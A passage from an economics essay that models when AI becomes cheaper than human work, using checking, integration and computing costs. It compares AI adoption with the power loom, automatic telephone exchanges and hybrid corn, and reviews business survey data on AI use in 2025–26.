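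Applied to the whole $430, the formula gives 0.8 years at a 13-fold yearly fall and 2 years at a threefold fall. Both answers are too early, because they assume that checking and integration get cheaper as fast as computing does. If those two costs stay the same, the crossing time is

t = ln(C / (h − s)) / ln g

Here C is today's computing cost, h is the cost of the person, and s is the sum of the costs that don't fall. Checking and integration take up $30 of the person's $50 cost, so computing must drop from $400 to $20, a 20-fold fall. That takes about 1.2 years if computing costs fall 13-fold a year and 2.7 years if they fall threefold a year. If checking costs $45, checking and integration total $55, and AI would cost more than the person even if computing were free.

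| Yearly fall in computing cost | $20 of checking | $39 of checking | $45 of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 5.9 years | 11.7 years | Never |
| Twofold | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | Never |
| Threefold | 2.7 years | 5.5 years | Never |
| 13-fold | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | Never |

The first row uses Zhu's estimate of how fast the price per token falls at a fixed level of capability. At the other extreme, *The Price of Progress* cites an analysis in which token prices for a given benchmark score may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Most of the uncertainty about dates comes from the slower rates of decline. With $20 of checking, and compared with a 13-fold yearly fall, a 1,000-fold fall brings the crossing forward by only nine months, while a 40 per cent fall delays it by almost five years.

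The word "never" in the table also depends on the assumption that checking will always cost $45. Suppose better models make fewer mistakes, so that checking gets 20 per cent cheaper each year. AI then breaks even after about 1.5 years if the cost of computing falls 13-fold a year, and after 2.9 years if it falls threefold. A modest improvement in checking can therefore change the forecast from "never" to less than three years. Because the evidence on checking costs is thin, a forecaster most needs a wide range for this estimate.

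### Pay, volume and new firms

Workers who compete with a machine may accept less pay, as hand weavers did. If pay falls by 20 per cent for the worker and for equally paid people who check the AI's output, the task costs $40 by hand and checking costs $16. If computing costs fall threefold each year, AI then takes 3.1 years to break even instead of 2.7. Pay would have to fall by two-thirds to stop AI from ever breaking even. Weavers' pay in east Lancashire fell by roughly that much between the start of the nineteenth century and 1826.

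The amount of work affects both the cost per task and the number of jobs. If a firm spends $100,000 a year on integration and has 10,000 tasks a year, integration costs $10 a task. A firm with 2,500 tasks would pay $40 a task, and with another $20 a task for checking, it could never save money. The bakery in the MIT study had the same problem.

Forecasting job losses requires a separate calculation from forecasting AI use. Suppose computing becomes almost free and competition lowers the price of a task from $50 to $30. If use grows by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price, customers spend about $33 on human checking for every $50 they used to spend on people. If use grows by 2 per cent instead, they spend about $56, so people earn more from the trade than before even though AI does most of each task.

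New firms may have lower integration costs because they can choose their software and divide up the work with AI in mind. Suppose integration costs a new firm $5 a task and an established one $25. If checking costs each firm $20 a task and computing costs fall threefold each year, the new firm breaks even after 2.5 years and the established firm after 4. A survey of established firms in the third year would find that they were right not to switch, but it would miss the new rivals already taking their customers.

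### How much time do other changes need?

Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction from the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues. A *point solution* fits into existing work with few other changes, as when a bank uses AI to spot fraudulent payments. A *system solution* pays off only after a firm redesigns much of what it does, as when an online shop starts sending out goods before customers order them.

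A machine can replace labour directly and still depend on other changes for its full benefit. Barcode scanners replaced some of the work of shop cashiers in the 1970s, but shops got the full benefit only after they had new inventory software and trained staff, and after suppliers had printed codes on their packaging. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for such problems where a task has become a bottleneck for the rest of the organisation, as the switchboard had at AT&T.

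Suppose AI will break even in 1.2 years and a firm needs three years to reorganise. If the firm waits for break-even before it starts reorganising, it will be using AI fully after 4.2 years. If it starts today, it will be ready after three. Neither date would change much if computing got cheaper twice as fast.

### Would this have worked for looms and telephones?

A forecaster in 1806 could have followed the same steps for the power loom. The task was to make a finished piece of plain cotton cloth. Apart from yarn, which cost the same by either method, every large cost fell as looms got faster. The power loom already roughly broke even, but weavers' pay was unusually high, and a careful forecaster would have asked whether the loom would still break even if pay returned to its old level. Allen estimates that it would then have needed to run at about 70 picks a minute to break even, twice its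 speed at the time.

Nobody in 1806 had a long record of loom speeds to project from. A forecaster who guessed that looms would get between 2 and 6 per cent faster each year would have expected average speeds to cross 70 picks between 1818 and 1841. They did so in the early 1820s, so the range would have been right but too wide to help a manufacturer much.

The forecast would have been wrong about pay, which fell so far that the hand loom stayed competitive for striped and fancy cloth. More data could also have misled the forecaster. Between 1806 and 1820, average loom speeds rose by about 4.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the average loom would have run at about 380 picks a minute in 1860, but it ran at 200. A range for g should therefore allow for a slowdown even after many years of steady improvement.

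For telephones, a forecaster in 1912 could have used Buckley's estimates, which put automatic exchanges at about 16 per cent cheaper than manual ones at 6,000 lines and about equal in cost at 500. Following the steps, the forecaster would have expected new networks to automate first, then large cities as their switchboards wore out, and finally small towns. The order would have been right, but the dates too early. If switchboards lasted 15 years, the large cities should have finished converting by about 1927. AT&T opened its first dial exchange only in 1919 and, according to Feigenbaum and Gross, mechanised somewhat more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but they think both were too short to explain the delay.

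The independent companies would have been a poor guide to how long AT&T needed, because they had only local networks to convert. Adoption in small towns would have been hard to forecast, because estimates of the size at which automatic exchanges saved money differed widely. A forecaster who expected automatic switching to eliminate operators would have been wrong for decades. If a switch cuts the number of operators needed for each call by three-quarters and calls quadruple, the total number of operators stays the same.

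In both cases the procedure would have been better at identifying who would adopt first than at predicting when the rest would follow.

### Why does adoption take years after break-even?

Even an innovation that needs few other changes takes time to spread. Hybrid seed gave American farmers 15 to 20 per cent more corn per acre. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) describes its spread in each region by when it started, how fast it went and where it levelled off. On the paper's scale, a region with a speed of 1 took four years to go from 12 to 88 per cent of its corn acreage, and a region with a speed of 0.5 took eight. Farmers switched fastest where they had most to gain, but almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

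Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, but those in parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that level until after 1948. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers, since breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, use levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent because hybrid seed wasn't profitable on poorer land. AI adoption could follow the same pattern if AI suits general office work before anyone adapts it to a particular trade.

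Industrial equipment spread more slowly. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) examines 12 important innovations in the coal, steel, railway and brewing industries. Mansfield's later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms in an industry to start using one. *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (Metcalfe) reports that half of an industry's firms typically did so within five to ten years. Differences in profitability and investment size explained about nine-tenths of the variation in speed.

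Firms that had started using a new machine could still take years to finish replacing the old ones. Of 30 American railways that Mansfield examined, more than 70 per cent took over eight years to replace steam locomotives fully with diesels. All of these innovations eventually succeeded, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often firms try an innovation and give it up.

Firms also differ in what they would gain, as farms did with the reaper. Even if every firm knew all the costs and acted without delay, adoption would be gradual because firms would break even at different times. David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, calls this a "moving equilibrium". In the AI example with $20 of checking, suppose staff cost one firm $80 a task and another $32. If computing costs fall threefold a year, the firms break even almost three years apart. If they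 fall 13-fold a year, the gap is only 15 months. Rapidly falling prices therefore make adoption earlier and more sudden if cost is what holds firms back, but they don't shorten the time that reorganisation takes.

### How many businesses use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share reporting that they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

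Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that AI use averaged 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 per cent among those with fewer than 50. In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of an executive order. The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25 per cent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

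Other measures give much higher figures. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares three from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18 per cent of firms used AI, a survey of workers found that about 41 per cent used generative AI for their jobs, and the Atlanta Fed's business survey gave 78 per cent. The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees, so one executive who reports some use of AI counts for the firm's whole workforce. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 per cent of businesses in the payments company Ramp's transaction data paid for AI in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) points out that Ramp's measure misses free tools and AI built into other software.

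These figures don't measure how much work AI has taken over. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Two-thirds of users relied on it only to help people with their tasks, and 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three.

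A forecaster can still compare the pace of first use with that of earlier technologies. On a standard S-shaped curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. Among American firms, the ratio for AI grew at an annual rate of about 66 per cent between November 2025 and October 2026. The table shows the same calculation for power looms and electric motors, using the shares given earlier.

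| Technology | What the share measures | Years from 12 to 88 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Corn acreage in a region | 4 to 8 |
| AI in American firms, at the 2025–26 pace | Firms with any recent use | About 8 |
| Power loom in Britain | Cotton cloth | About 19 |
| Electric motors in American factories | Power capacity | About 28 |

At this pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028. The estimate uses less than a year of data and assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. The comparison also overstates AI's relative pace, because a firm counts as a user after one employee tries a chatbot, whereas the other rows measure how much of the work had changed. In Iowa, too, the share of farmers who had tried hybrid seed was higher than the share of corn grown from it.

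Businesses' own plans are a reasonable short-term guide to AI adoption. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that checked what businesses expected against what they reported half a year afterwards. Their answers from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share of AI users would rise by more than a quarter, but the actual rise was 14 per cent. By the end of 2025, their expectations had become more accurate. Just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

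### Will AI spread faster than earlier machines?

The best reason to expect faster adoption is that a firm can try AI without buying a machine. It pays by the token or by subscription and can stop at any time, so a high hurdle rate or the fear of being stuck with the wrong equipment matters much less. A supplier can also provide an improved model to every customer at once, whereas AT&T had to convert its exchanges one by one. Competition should also keep prices falling. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best ones.

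AI may also speed up some of the complementary changes. The McKinsey survey in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Earlier machines did little of the work of installing themselves, but if AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, integration will get cheaper too.

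The first reason to predict slower adoption is reliability. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). This is one organisation's test, but it covers the kind of unstructured work that exam scores don't measure. As long as the models' work falls short of that standard, someone has to check it.

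Smaller organisations also seem to find it harder to use AI agents widely. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Large firms may find expansion easier because they can spread integration costs over many tasks.

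Supply could also limit adoption. Metcalfe points out that an innovation's spread depends on how fast its makers can supply it, as well as on how many people want it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If demand outgrew the combined gains in capacity and efficiency, prices might stop falling so quickly, and firms that had planned around the old rate would have to wait.

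AI will probably reach most firms sooner than power looms or electric motors did, because a first trial costs little. How soon it will replace much of the work people do is less certain. The surveys that found hardly any effect on jobs covered the period up to early 2026, before the newest models came out, so they don't rule out a rapid change. But they show that AI can be widely used for years before it replaces much of that work.

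### What should change a forecast?

In the earlier example with $20 of checking and computing costs that fall threefold each year, AI breaks even after 2.7 years. If the firm then takes a year to reorganise, it will be using AI fully after 3.7 years. The table shows how new evidence would change this forecast.

| New evidence | Change in the example | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| People need less time to check each result | Checking costs $10, not $20 | 4 months earlier |
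| More results need a full check | Checking costs $30 | 8 months later |
| Computing gets cheaper faster | Fivefold a year, not threefold | 10 months earlier |
| Pay falls for people who do the task | 20 per cent lower | 4 months later |
| Firms have fewer suitable tasks | Integration costs $20, not $10 | 8 months later |
| Reorganisation takes longer | Three years, not one | 2 years later |

The most useful evidence would be a firm's records of what it spends on each accepted result, including staff time, over at least a year. Uber's unpublished figures on accepted code changes would be more useful to forecasters than another fall in token prices. Forecasters can also look at how many people new firms employ for a given amount of work, because these firms have no old system to protect. If they still hire about as many people as established firms, the costs that don't fall are probably larger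 than the forecaster assumed.

When using the Census Bureau's data to forecast replacement, a forecaster should give more weight to a rise in the number of business functions in which each firm uses AI than to a rise in the number of firms using it. If firms start to report job cuts in the functions where they use AI most, the forecaster should allow less time for reorganisation. One company's decision to rehire staff matters to the forecast only if it reveals a checking cost or type of failure that other companies are likely to share.
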